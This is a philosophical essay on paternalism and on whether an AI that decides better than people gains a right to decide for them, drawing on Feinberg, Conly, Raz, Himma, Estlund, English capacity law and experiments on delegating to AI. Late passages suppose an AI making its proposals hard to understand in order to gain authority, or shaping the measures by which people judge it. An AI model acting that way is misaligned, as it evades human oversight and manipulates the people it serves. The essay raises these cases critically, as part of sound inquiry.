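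Feinberg's version is too strict, however. He counts even a small invasion as a violation of sovereignty, so on his view a seat belt law violates a driver's sovereignty if its only purpose is to protect the driver, even though buckling a belt takes about two seconds and saves a great many lives. Feinberg tried to justify some such rules by the costs that accidents impose on others, but most people's confidence in seat belts does not seem to depend on those costs. A defender of sovereignty could instead permit very slight intrusions when the stakes are high, but would then need to explain what makes an intrusion slight. Authorship suggests that an intrusion is slight when it has little effect on a person's life story. Having to wear a seat belt has little effect on almost anyone's, but losing the choice about the restaurant might well change the restaurateur's.

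It is also unclear what counts as a person's own affair. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a boy who starts smoking although he knows that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit suggested that we treat such imprudence much as we treat harm to someone else. If the old man he becomes counts as a third party, the boy does not have sole authority over whether to smoke, and the patient's refusal of surgery is no longer purely her business. But by the same reasoning, a person would lack the authority to take out a mortgage, get married or train for nine years as a surgeon, because those choices also affect her later self.

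The most serious difficulty is deciding which choices count as voluntary. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which permits others to step in when a choice is not voluntary enough, and he wanted a higher standard for choices that are more dangerous or harder to reverse. Human observers notice only obvious failings, such as drunkenness or delusion. A very capable AI might find haste, fear or wishful thinking behind almost every bad decision. It might trace the patient's dread of hospitals to something that happened when she was six. If every such influence made a choice involuntary, sovereignty would protect only choices that nobody wanted to block. Its defenders therefore need a threshold that does not change as detection improves. The capacity threshold meets this need because it requires only that the patient can understand and weigh the decision, whatever shaped her reasons.

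### The dignity of risk

Disabled people and their allies have long claimed a right to make their own mistakes, even though many of their human guardians were careful, kind and better informed. In Sweden in the late 1960s, Bengt Nirje formed a group of people with and without intellectual disabilities. The members planned outings, went on them, and met afterwards to discuss how they went. Nirje said that "to be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail," and he told the members without disabilities to let the others make their own decisions, mistakes included.

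Robert Perske named the idea "the dignity of risk" in a 1972 article. He argued that overprotection looks kind but can smother people and strip them of their hopes, and that many of our best achievements come after we have failed and tried again. This is an argument about growth, and one could reply that a wise enough guardian would let people fail sometimes. But Perske also wrote that "there can be crippling indignity in safety". That objection does not depend on how well the protected person's life turns out, and it is close to what Feinberg meant by sovereignty.

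Perske had prudent risks in mind. He did not want people to walk blindly into something that was bound to end badly, and he thought a risk was real only when nobody knew beforehand whether the person could succeed. An AI that forecasts well leaves fewer real risks. On Perske's account, the restaurateur's claim gets weaker as the forecast gets more certain, while on Feinberg's it stays the same. Feinberg's account seems better here, because a person can have reasons to attempt something that will fail, such as nursing a dying relative or running for office in a hopeless district.

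Some of the indignity also came from unequal treatment. A man in a group home might need permission to take the bus, while his brother was free to marry badly and gamble away his wages. If an AI overrode everyone's choices, the inequality would disappear, but the rest of the indignity would remain, because putting his brother under guardianship too would not help the man in the group home.

### Conly's case for coercion

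The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks that defenders of liberty have overrated it. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she defends coercive paternalism, under which the state simply forbids some choices, such as smoking, for the chooser's own good. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

1. People often choose means that defeat their own ends. They want long lives and comfortable retirements, but they smoke and do not save.
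2. These errors come from biases that information and effort do not reliably cure.
3. Leaving people alone with their errors does them serious harm.
4. Respecting people means responding to what they are actually like, and they are less rational than liberals have supposed.
5. So the state may prevent a choice if it really conflicts with the chooser's long-term ends, and if the measure works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to prevent the choice.

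Conly judges people's choices by their own goals, so she considers smoking a mistake for a smoker who wants to see his grandchildren grow up. She thinks nudges are a poor compromise because they manipulate people and still let many of them ruin their health. She also rejects the claim that bans are insulting. Everyone, including legislators, has the biases that lead to such mistakes, so a ban on cigarettes doesn't demean anyone in particular.

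The usual objections to Conly's conclusion are that legislators are biased too, that interest groups will capture them, and that one rule cannot suit everybody. None of these applies to the AI. It could even work out which smokers would, on full reflection, rather smoke and die at 65, and let them keep smoking. Anyone who values choice only as a means has no good objection left and should probably accept Conly's conclusion.

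The other grounds do support replies, one of which concerns respect. A doctor can believe that dread is distorting a patient's judgement, tell her so, and still wait for her signature. Conly is right that an accurate view of someone's abilities is not an insult, but it does not follow that taking over the decision does no wrong. Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it involves a low opinion of the other person's competence, a view that Enoch finds in Jonathan Quong and rejects. That view makes it hard to explain what is wrong with overriding someone who agrees that the AI is more competent. The restaurateur agrees that it is, and she would still object if the bank kept her money.

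Another reply is that Conly's conditions might permit an AI to interfere much more than a legislator. They keep today's legislators out of careers and marriages largely because no legislator knows whom anyone should marry, but an AI might know. If it applied her conditions to one decision at a time, it could block the restaurant, then the move to another city, then the fiancé, each time with a net gain, until the woman had only trivial choices left, like the man in Raz's pit. Conly can answer that the loss of authorship is itself a harm, and that a competent AI would count it and stop well before then. It probably would. But the woman would then keep her choices only as long as the AI calculated that letting her choose was better on balance.

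The disagreement is now about who should weigh authorship against the other goods in her life. Conly could say that the AI would use the woman's own weights, so nothing is lost, but this assumes that she has such weights before she decides. Raz thought that valuable options are often incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Adventure and security may be like this for the restaurateur. If she settles how much each matters to her partly by choosing, there was no fact beforehand for the AI to know better than she did. This argument does not apply to every choice. The patient may know that she prefers thirty more years to avoiding two weeks on a ward, and still be unable to make herself go.

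Conly's argument is most convincing about small things such as trans fats and seat belts, where hardly any authorship of one's life is at stake. Cigarettes are a harder case. Many smokers want to stop, and they could ask an AI or anyone else to keep cigarettes away from them, which would not override their choice. Coercion is needed only for smokers who refuse, and it is their claim to decide for themselves that is in dispute.

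### What people pay to decide

Conly's conditions require counting what people lose when someone else decides for them, and economists have tried to measure part of that loss. It is hard to measure because people may keep a decision when they think they will decide better, rather than because they care about deciding.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to separate these motives. According to a working paper on the same experiment (Owens et al., 2012), students at the University of Delaware looked briefly at logic questions, some for themselves and some for an anonymous partner, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner did. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices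 if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control. In the working paper, however, the most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred not to be in control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied decisions that also affected another person. Participants could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or hand that right to a partner. Later they valued the resulting prospects as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Most had required a better prospect before handing over the decision than these valuations could explain.

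A cleaner test removes the practical benefit of choosing. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, published in June 2026, Freundt, Herz and Kopp identified, for each of 1,422 online participants, two lotteries that the person liked about equally. They then measured what the person would pay to choose between them instead of letting someone else choose. While 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay not to choose. On average, people would give up 5 percent of the expected value to choose. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14 percent, and those who preferred not to would pay 9 percent.

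In other experiments, people could delegate their choices to a machine. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, analysed data from 50 people in London who picked between pairs of coloured shapes. A correct pick could win them £10 or, in another round, save them from losing £10. The outcomes were random, so nobody could do better than chance. On each trial, participants could pay an algorithm to pick for them after seeing its success rate and fee. Someone who cared only about money would have delegated half the time, but participants did so only about 29 percent of the time. They kept nearly half of the choices that they should have delegated on financial grounds, and delegated only about 5 percent of those they should have kept.

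In the rounds with gains, people were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves only when delegating was worth £8.15 on average, compared with £5 for choosing. Overconfidence explained some of this gap, since participants thought they chose correctly about 57 percent of the time. After allowing for that, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a premium on choosing for oneself of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Participants also estimated quite accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests that they knew they were losing money.

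This result is hard to use in support of authorship, because picking one random shape over another doesn't express a person's values or affect the course of their life. People still paid a good deal to do it, so they seem to have been paying for the final say itself.

Findings about an algorithm that picks shapes may not apply to an AI that hires staff. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants could delegate to an AI or to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Freundt and colleagues similarly found that the average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss, although 46.7 percent would still pay. Perhaps people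 want to choose partly because they dislike having another person's will imposed on them. If so, they might object less to the AI's decision than to a bank enforcing it.

Keeping control can also leave other people worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that traded better than humans do. In one game it proposed moves, in another it commented on the player's own moves, and in a third the player could let it trade alone. Of the participants, 44 percent preferred the version that proposed moves and only 19 percent preferred the one that traded alone. But groups gained significantly only when they had access to the AI that traded alone, because in the other games players changed or ignored its good proposals. Nobody had told the players how strong the AI was, so some may have doubted it. When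 players delegated, trading partners without AI help gained 21.6 percent more.

Outside the laboratory, how much people want an AI to do varies with the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, from April to July 2026, about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. In 16 percent of all answers, people wanted the AI to do nothing, and in 15 percent they wanted it to do everything. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8 percent of people wanted it to do nothing. For communication, such as translating, 25.3 percent wanted to hand over the entire task.

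People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it, which fits the idea that people value authorship of their lives. But trust in the AI mattered much more. How far a task affected someone's long-term well-being or identity made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors, although one would expect it to if people were guarding authorship of the parts of life that matter most to them.

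Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that respondents often wanted to keep oversight or final authority. Yet only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or decide, while 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some respondents may have assumed they would have the final say, and people who wanted no AI help did not get this question. The survey also asked about an AI that could do the task, not one that would do it better, so it measures what people would like to hand over today more than what they would insist on deciding themselves even if an AI would decide better.

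### Why a preference is not a right

These experiments show that many people care about deciding for themselves, even when they know they will lose something by it. This does not establish that they have a right to decide, because people want many things to which they have no right. In Driver's example, the couple on the train would have paid something to sit together, but the man in the window seat did not wrong either of them by staying in his seat.

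The size of a preference also cannot support a claim against interference, because a larger gain can outweigh it. If the restaurateur would pay 14 percent of her savings to make the decision herself, a gain of 20 percent outweighs that preference. On this reasoning, the bank could keep her money, credit her with the difference and owe her nothing more. But others may not take a decision from her just because they can give her the price at which she would sell it. Her willingness to pay gives a paternalist good reason to leave her alone more often, but no reason to stop weighing her preference against the gains from interfering.

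The preference is also less stable than a right should be. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) found that people became more willing to let someone else pick an investment when they first had to think about the options. If the restaurateur's claim against the bank rested on this preference, she could lose it by reading the brochure carefully, which would be strange.

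The preference for choosing may even have an origin that weakens it as evidence. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people came to value choice in itself because the things they chose usually suited them better and taught them how to get more of the same. On this account, valuing choice is a rule of thumb that developed when nobody else could choose better for us, and it fails once somebody or something can. This should make us suspicious of the feeling that choice must be improving our lives, but it does less to weaken the belief that others have no right to take over. Someone can notice that she holds on to decisions out of habit and still deny that her bank has the right to make them for her. Most of our moral convictions presumably have a similar history, including the conviction that we ought to help people who are harming themselves.

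People who would rather not choose are the clearest evidence that the right to decide for oneself does not depend on wanting to decide. More than a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues would have paid to avoid choosing. A surgeon still has to ask such people before operating, even if they only want to say that somebody else should choose. If their right depended on wanting to decide, he could operate without asking.

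## Whether greater competence gives a right to decide

The surgeon has to ask because the decision belongs to the patient. But someone could agree that choosing for oneself is valuable and still wonder why the patient should decide when the hospital's AI would decide better. People already obey others who are more competent. Passengers follow a ship's captain in a storm, and a passenger who insisted on judging each order for himself would endanger everyone on board. If the captain is in charge because he is more competent, an AI that is better than everyone at nearly everything might have the same authority over nearly everything.

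The most developed argument of this kind is Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answered, roughly, that an authority must serve its subjects by helping them do what they already had reason to do. Raz also called the autonomous person part author of his own life, and his theory tries to make room for both ideas.

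### The service conception

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that someone must satisfy to have authority over a person on some matter:

1. The person would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to her if she followed the authority's directives than if she did not. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
2. On this matter, it is better for her to act on those reasons than to decide for herself. This is the independence condition.
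3. The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. This is the dependence thesis.

These reasons can be moral or self-interested, and they apply even to people who are unaware of them. A driver, for example, has a reason to brake for a cyclist he has not seen.

The hospital's AI satisfies the first condition almost by assumption. (The AI is better by a standard the patient accepts, while Raz's reasons do not depend on what she accepts, but suppose that her standard matches those reasons.) It satisfies the third if it works from her reasons and not, say, from the hospital's budget. So whether it has authority over her depends on the second condition.

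Raz also held that a legitimate directive pre-empts the reasons behind it, meaning that it replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons rather than adding one more reason to them. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz compared this to a court judgment, which the losing party may not reopen by presenting the same arguments again.

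The operator could instead treat the targeting system's verdict as strong evidence and then make up her own mind, but this improves the result only if she is right in most of the cases where she overrides the system. Suppose that she and the system each classify the same 100 trucks as civilian or military. The system gets 2 wrong, she gets 10 wrong, and they never make a mistake about the same truck. They therefore disagree about 12 trucks, and the system is right about 10 of them. If she always follows the system, she makes 2 mistakes. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements and picks that half no better than chance, she can expect to make 6.

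### Where deciding for oneself matters more

The normal justification thesis alone leaves no room for a right to err. The worse a person's mistakes are, the more she would gain by obeying the AI, and the stronger its claim to authority becomes. Raz's independence condition lets her keep a decision that the AI would make better, but only on matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. On other matters, the better chooser may have authority. In the argument for the patient, by contrast, nobody loses a claim to choose merely because someone else would choose better.

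Placani illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The condition easily holds for a member who doesn't care about such things, since getting the marina's rules right matters more than making them himself. It might fail for a member to whom the decision was an important exercise of autonomy. So whether the condition holds can depend on the person as well as the subject of the decision.

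The independence condition holds when getting a decision right matters more than making it oneself. For the patient's dose of anaesthetic, getting it right matters far more, so she should accept the AI's figure. It is more plausible that she should decide for herself whether to have the operation and how to spend what may be her last year. But the operation would probably give her another thirty years. If gaining those years matters more than making the decision about the operation herself, the condition holds for that decision too, and she has no right to err.

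The answer depends on what counts as a "matter". If we apply the condition to each decision, the patient keeps a decision only when her mistake would do little enough harm. If we apply it to kinds of decision, such as what others may do to her body, she keeps all decisions of that kind, including the disastrous ones. The second reading fits the rest of Raz's theory better. Authority is supposed to spare people from weighing the reasons for every decision, and on the first reading nobody could tell who had authority over a decision without first working out how much harm a mistake would do.

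There may also be no fact about which value is greater. Placani argues that improving one's conformity with reason and deciding for oneself can be incommensurable, in which case a person cannot tell whether the independence condition holds. Placani presents this as a problem for Raz, whose theory requires that people can recognise a legitimate authority. It is less of a problem for the patient, because the hospital is claiming authority over her, and she should keep the decision if nobody can show that the condition holds.

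The condition fails for the driver's choice of destination, since a person should decide for himself whether to visit his sister or the seaside. It holds for braking distances, because choosing when to brake makes hardly anyone's life more their own, and the reasons that apply to the driver include the cyclist's safety. Whether he should drive at all falls between these cases. The condition clearly holds for a commuter who would rather be reading, but less clearly for someone who has spent thirty years restoring and driving old cars, although he could perhaps enjoy much of that on a private track.

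The independence condition holds most clearly for the operator's judgement that the truck is military. If she is wrong, she kills civilians, and having worked it out for herself is worth almost nothing by comparison. But suppose the system correctly classifies a truck as military and she refuses to fire because she will not kill anyone. She is then deciding whether to become someone who kills, and the case for leaving that decision to her is much stronger. The condition therefore protects some refusals to kill without protecting the corresponding decisions to kill.

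Even where the condition holds, an authority in Raz's sense has only the power to impose duties. If the hospital's AI had authority over the patient's treatment and told her to have the operation, she would have a duty to have it, and so would lose her liberty to refuse. She could still have a claim against being operated on by force, just as she did after breaking her promise to her daughter. Overriding her refusal would need a further argument.

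### Whether an expert can give orders

The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks that competence does not even establish the duty to obey. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...* (2007), he argues against several readings of the normal justification thesis.

Himma objects to the thesis as an account of when it is sensible to accept someone's authority, because people can usually benefit from an expert's judgement by giving it great weight without letting it replace their own. Many people with cancer check their doctors' advice against the latest research, because a generalist cannot keep up with every field. Perhaps most of those who disagree with their doctor should still do what the doctor recommends, but they can reach that conclusion through their own reasoning.

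Himma accepts that the objection to letting a more competent adviser decide depends on how large the gap in competence is. A patient who cannot competently assess her doctor's advice may do herself serious harm by second-guessing it, and it may then be reasonable to let the doctor's judgement replace hers. The same may be true if she knows that an adviser is sincere and infallible about her interests. Himma regards such cases as exceptions, but an AI that had read all the research and knew her medical history better than she did would make them common, so the objection is weakest when the AI is furthest ahead.

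*Against Deference to Authority* suggests another alternative to pre-emption, which is an automatic habit of obeying the state that a person can still break. It argues that this habit is likely to lead to better results than deference that shuts out all contrary reasons. An operator with a similar habit would follow the targeting system on every truck, unless she saw children climbing out of one it had classified as military. This seems a sensible way to work with a system that is better overall but occasionally makes a glaring mistake. However, it is still a way of obeying, and someone who already thinks the operator should defer can adopt it.

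Himma has a stronger objection, which does not depend on the size of the gap in competence. If an adviser were never wrong about morality and always directed people to do what morality requires, everyone ought to do what the adviser directed, but only because they already had those duties. The adviser would just be reporting them. For example, a driver whose AI tells him to brake for a cyclist should do so to protect the cyclist.

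Raz could reply that authorities do create duties when people need to coordinate. Nobody has a duty to drive on the left until some rule settles which side to use. Himma answers that the rule matters because other drivers will follow it, which makes driving on the other side dangerous. The rule's source matters only insofar as it affects what people do. If that is right, a traffic AI could change what drivers ought to do without having a right to their obedience.

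Being right about someone's duty also does not determine who may enforce it. In Himma's example, a child steals from a neighbour. Although the neighbour has been wronged, it would ordinarily be wrong for the neighbour to punish the child, because that is for the parents to do. The parents have this standing because of their relationship to the child, and the neighbour could not acquire it by being a better judge of theft. No AI can do better than an adviser who never errs. So if infallibility would not give that adviser a right to enforce its directives, greater competence cannot give the hospital's AI such a right.

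Himma also suggests that nobody may coerce a person who has done nothing blameworthy. This may be true of punishment, but it is too strong as a rule about all interference. A health authority may quarantine a traveller who caught a dangerous disease through no fault of his own, and a passer-by may seize the man about to cross Mill's unsafe bridge. The quarantine is justified by the danger to other people and the seizure by what the man himself wants, and knowing best would not be enough to justify either.

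Himma then imagines two countries whose citizens are as fallible as ordinary people. Coercia's officials never make a mistake about what people ought to do, and their laws require exactly that. They also regard the citizens as an inferior race, ignore everything they say, and would be overthrown if the citizens had the chance. Consentia's officials are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them, and get a hearing before important decisions. Himma thinks the normal justification thesis gets these cases backwards, because it counts Coercia's government as legitimate and gives no verdict on Consentia's.

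The example is less decisive than it looks, because much of what is repellent about Coercia is its officials' racism. An AI could govern as well as they do without despising anyone. It could consult people constantly, since they know things that would help it decide. Someone might find such a government acceptable but be appalled by Coercia. I suspect many people would still object if the AI listened politely to everyone but nobody could ever remove it. Their objection would then be about who controls the government, not about contempt.

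Himma also complains that the thesis sets no limits on what an authority may regulate or how it may punish. He argues that it would let the state outlaw most kinds of sex if morality forbade them, and execute people for parking in front of fire hydrants. The independence condition answers the first complaint, since people should clearly decide for themselves whom to sleep with. It doesn't answer the second, because choosing where to park is not an important exercise of autonomy. Even if a government is excellent at deciding where people should park, that doesn't give it a right to kill them for parking somewhere else. Raz's view may allow for this point too. Placani notes that Raz later said his two conditions of legitimacy, the normal justification thesis and the independence condition, are not always sufficient.

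### The expert/boss fallacy

The political philosopher David Estlund coined the name "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from competence to authority. His book *Democratic Authority* (2008) defends democracy while accepting that some people know better than others. In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he used the term against the economist Bryan Caplan over the idea of giving economists more votes than other people. Estlund compared the reasoning to an obvious non sequitur, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The natural response is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

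Estlund argues that the argument lacks a premise connecting expertise with authority. Raz's service conception supplies one, so anyone who accepts that conception is not committing a fallacy, though the premise may be false. Estlund accepts that someone can be boss. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that his question can have a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" is not one.

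Estlund argues that a claim to expertise can support political authority only if it is generally acceptable, at least among reasonable people. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and he thinks this defeats the economists' claim to rule, even if they do know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", the answer a majority would have to give. He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy was justified.

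Caplan's reply has some force against majorities, who do tell other people what to do, but none against the patient. She isn't trying to rule anyone, and she can say she should decide because it is her body. The hospital is the one that needs a reason to be boss. Firing, by contrast, is a drastic way for the operator to impose her judgement on the people in the truck, so they could fairly ask what makes *her* boss. She can't defend herself by pointing to the expert/boss fallacy, because being human doesn't give her authority over them any more than being an expert would.

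Estlund's test, which asks whether people can reasonably doubt that someone knows best, may not protect the patient for long. It is reasonable to doubt economists because they disagree and are often wrong. If an AI's medical forecasts had been accurate for years and anyone could check them, it might no longer be reasonable to doubt that it knew best. In the hardest version of the case, the patient herself doesn't doubt it. She is still protected by Estlund's point that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide, which holds even when everyone agrees who the expert is.

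### A threshold instead of a ranking

Competence still seems to matter even if it doesn't settle who decides, because nobody thinks that a toddler may refuse surgery. The capacity threshold explains how it matters. A ranking rule would give each decision to whoever would make it best, but a threshold requires only a minimum level of competence and ignores differences above it. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre.

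The ranking rule has odd results even without AI. Suppose the patient knows more about her cancer than the junior doctor on duty, but less than the consultant, who is on holiday until Monday. Under the ranking rule, she would have the right to refuse surgery all weekend and lose it on Monday morning, although nothing about her had changed. A threshold avoids this by making her right to refuse depend only on her own abilities.

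In English law, the Mental Capacity Act sets a threshold for capacity, in addition to its rule on unwise decisions in section 1(4). Under sections 2 and 3, a person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The test does not compare the person with anyone else, so proof that an AI would decide far better than a patient is not evidence that the patient lacks capacity.

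The courts had reached much the same position before the Act. In 1993 the High Court heard the case of a man known as C, a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation at about 15 percent. C had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had had a great international career in medicine. He refused the amputation. The judge found that C nevertheless understood the treatment well enough to make the decision, and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent.

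In 2002 Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. They refused, and hoped that she would agree to rehabilitation. One argument against her capacity to decide was that she could not properly judge a life she had not tried. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected this argument, found that Ms B had capacity, and held that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She also warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of the decision, however grave its consequences. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off the ventilator and she died.

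A critic could say that if there is a threshold, competence must matter. We take decisions away from toddlers because they would decide badly, so we need a reason why competence should stop mattering above the threshold. The best reply is that a person needs the minimum competence for a choice to be her own, while further competence might improve the choice but does not make it more her own. Someone who cannot understand that surgery would save her life has not really chosen to die by refusing it, so overriding her refusal does not defeat a choice to die. Once she can understand and weigh this, the choice is hers, even if more medical knowledge might lead her to a better one.

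This reply also explains why the threshold can depend on the decision. In a 1992 case about a woman who had refused a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. A person might be able to choose lunch but not to weigh the risks of heart surgery. His principle gives no reason to require more capacity whenever a better decider is available.

### If adults were like children

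Suppose an AI is as far ahead of ordinary adults as they are ahead of a six-year-old. Parents may take their daughter to the dentist against her will, and most people would say they are justified because they understand her teeth and her future so much better than she does. If so, an AI with the same advantage over the parents would be justified in taking them to the dentist against their will.

Mill's principle of liberty applied only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children, and thought that those who still need others to take care of them must be protected from their own actions. In the same paragraph of *On Liberty*, he also excluded whole societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or childhood. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill had retired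 from the East India Company in 1858, after 35 years there and a year before the book appeared.

An obvious lesson is that people who profit from being guardians are bad judges of who needs one. A defender of AI rule could answer that this was a factual error, and that the AI's superiority is real. But even if the Company's officials had been better than Indians at running railways and courts, adult Indians would not have been children. They could understand their own affairs, weigh reasons and change their minds in response to argument. The comparison with childhood took a claim about who governed better and used it as if it were a claim about who could govern themselves at all. (Colonised peoples also had a claim to rule themselves as communities, which does not depend on this point.)

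Mill's own criterion did not support how he applied it to Indians. He held that compelling people for their own good stops being acceptable once they can be guided to their improvement "by conviction or persuasion". Indian adults were already past that threshold in 1859, and adults will still be past it however capable AI becomes, as long as they can follow an argument and act on it. Mill had in mind "free and equal discussion", though, and discussion with an AI that could talk anyone into anything would not be very equal. That inequality is a reason to restrain the AI's persuasion, but it hardly justifies letting the AI use force.

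The treatment of children also fits a threshold of competence better than a ranking. A surgeon may know vastly more about an operation than an adult patient, but still needs her consent. A father may know only slightly more about it than his six-year-old daughter, but he still decides for her. If the size of the gap in knowledge determined who decides, we would expect the surgeon to have more authority over the patient than the father has over his daughter. Parental authority is also supposed to end, and the father should be preparing his daughter to do without it. An AI given authority because of its greater competence would keep that authority permanently if adults could never catch up with it.

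The more disturbing version of the comparison is that adults, like children, may be missing something important without knowing it. A six-year-old who refuses an injection may be sure that she understands it, because she knows that it hurts and that she doesn't want it. But we can find out that she doesn't understand. She cannot say what will happen if she catches measles, or cannot remember the answer long enough to weigh it against the pain of the injection. The cancer patient can say that she will probably die within two years without surgery and probably live for another thirty with it. She may have no idea how the AI calculated those figures, but few patients ever understood the statistics behind their doctors' advice. She needs to understand what will happen to her, and the AI can tell her that in ordinary words.

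Tony Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. The paper considers what would happen to these theories if people could not follow how their rulers thought. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers with help from staff economists, and replace them. Rost calls this a bounded asymmetry. It becomes radical when overseers can no longer judge an expert's performance for themselves.

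Rost imagines a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, which humans can suspend and must periodically renew, and which at least tries to do its job. It still falls short, for structural reasons, on four of the six standards Rost applies. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by limiting the authority's scope and by ensuring that society could cope if it broke down. Rost thinks the other two need new theory. Citizens cannot accept or reject a justification that no human mind can follow, and they cannot effectively contest the decisions of an authority that will always be more capable than they are.

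Kirby shows that Raz, in his later work, required an authority's legitimacy to be knowable to its subjects. On Raz's theory, subjects don't have to follow an authority's reasoning if they can check its record. Rost replies that a radically superior AI could change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and could foresee and influence the measures by which people judged it. So even if the AI is more competent, people may have no way of knowing it. A wider gap in competence helps the AI satisfy the normal justification thesis, but can also make it harder for anyone to tell that it does.

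Raz was not consistent about this requirement. Kirby points out that Raz elsewhere upheld a government's authority over people who could never come to accept it, such as Nazis, and argues that Raz has to choose between the two positions. A defender of AI rule could choose the second, and add that toddlers cannot check their parents' records either. But other adults, including teachers, doctors and judges, monitor parents and can remove a child from bad ones. If every human were in the toddler's position, nobody would be left to monitor the AI.

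Rost's objection is stronger for governments than for hospitals. A city that adopts an AI's economic plan can't find out how it would have fared without it. A hospital can compare survival among patients with the same cancer who followed the AI's advice and those who ignored it, even if nobody understands how the AI reached its recommendations. So a patient can have good grounds for believing that the AI would choose better, as the hard case requires. But having those grounds also suggests that she is not like a child, since she can assess evidence about who is reliable and decide what to do with it.

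Some choices might still be beyond her understanding, however well they were explained. Suppose the AI offered to alter her brain to give her experiences unlike any that humans have had. If nobody could describe the result in terms that meant anything to her, she could not weigh it, and she would fall below the threshold for that decision. The threshold would be the same as before, but this decision would be beyond her, just as a decision about heart surgery is beyond someone who can only decide what to have for lunch. She would keep the right to make all her other decisions, including the one about her cancer.

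An AI that wanted more authority might then have a motive to make its proposals hard to understand. Rules like those in the Mental Capacity Act could guard against this. Under the Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. She counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. An AI that knew far more medicine than any doctor should also be able to explain it better, so patients who could not follow their doctors might be able to decide for themselves with its help.

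## Handing a decision to an AI and taking it back

Some patients who could decide with an AI's help would rather let it decide for them. Suppose the cancer patient hears the forecasts and tells the hospital's AI to choose. She has delegated the decision, which means she has given the AI the power to decide for her within a stated range, so nobody has overridden her. People differ in how much they want to delegate, but anyone who does it may wonder whether the result is still their own choice.

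Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count consenting to someone else's guidance as one way a person can govern herself. That seems right about the decision to delegate, but it doesn't follow that she is the author of everything the AI then decides. If a man asks a friend to pick a film, he can't complain that the friend imposed it on him, but the choice still reflects the friend's taste and not his. Laitinen and Sahlgren also cite Kant's view that blind obedience to authority is a failure of self-rule, and a patient who agreed once to everything and never reconsidered would come close to that.

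Someone who delegates a decision gives up her own judgement, at least temporarily, so any authorship she keeps must come from her values.

### Means and ends

A widower with £200,000 in savings might tell an AI to invest the money, avoiding tobacco shares, so that he can retire at 66. He has then delegated the means to a goal he chose. If the AI picks good funds, he has carried out his own plan with better help than a broker would have given him.

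Or the widower might tell the AI to do whatever it thinks most worthwhile with the money, which leaves the choice of end to the AI. If it founds a school for deaf children, he has paid for something good, but the school is not his project as it would have been if he had cared about deaf children and chosen it. He still gets some credit for generosity because he gave his money away, unlike the lottery winner, whose money would have been seized for charity.

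Laitinen and Sahlgren held that intelligent machines cannot weigh the value of new ends and get their fundamental ends from programmers. If this is still true, the widower has in effect let a company's staff choose his cause; otherwise he has let the AI choose it, and neither choice makes the cause his own.

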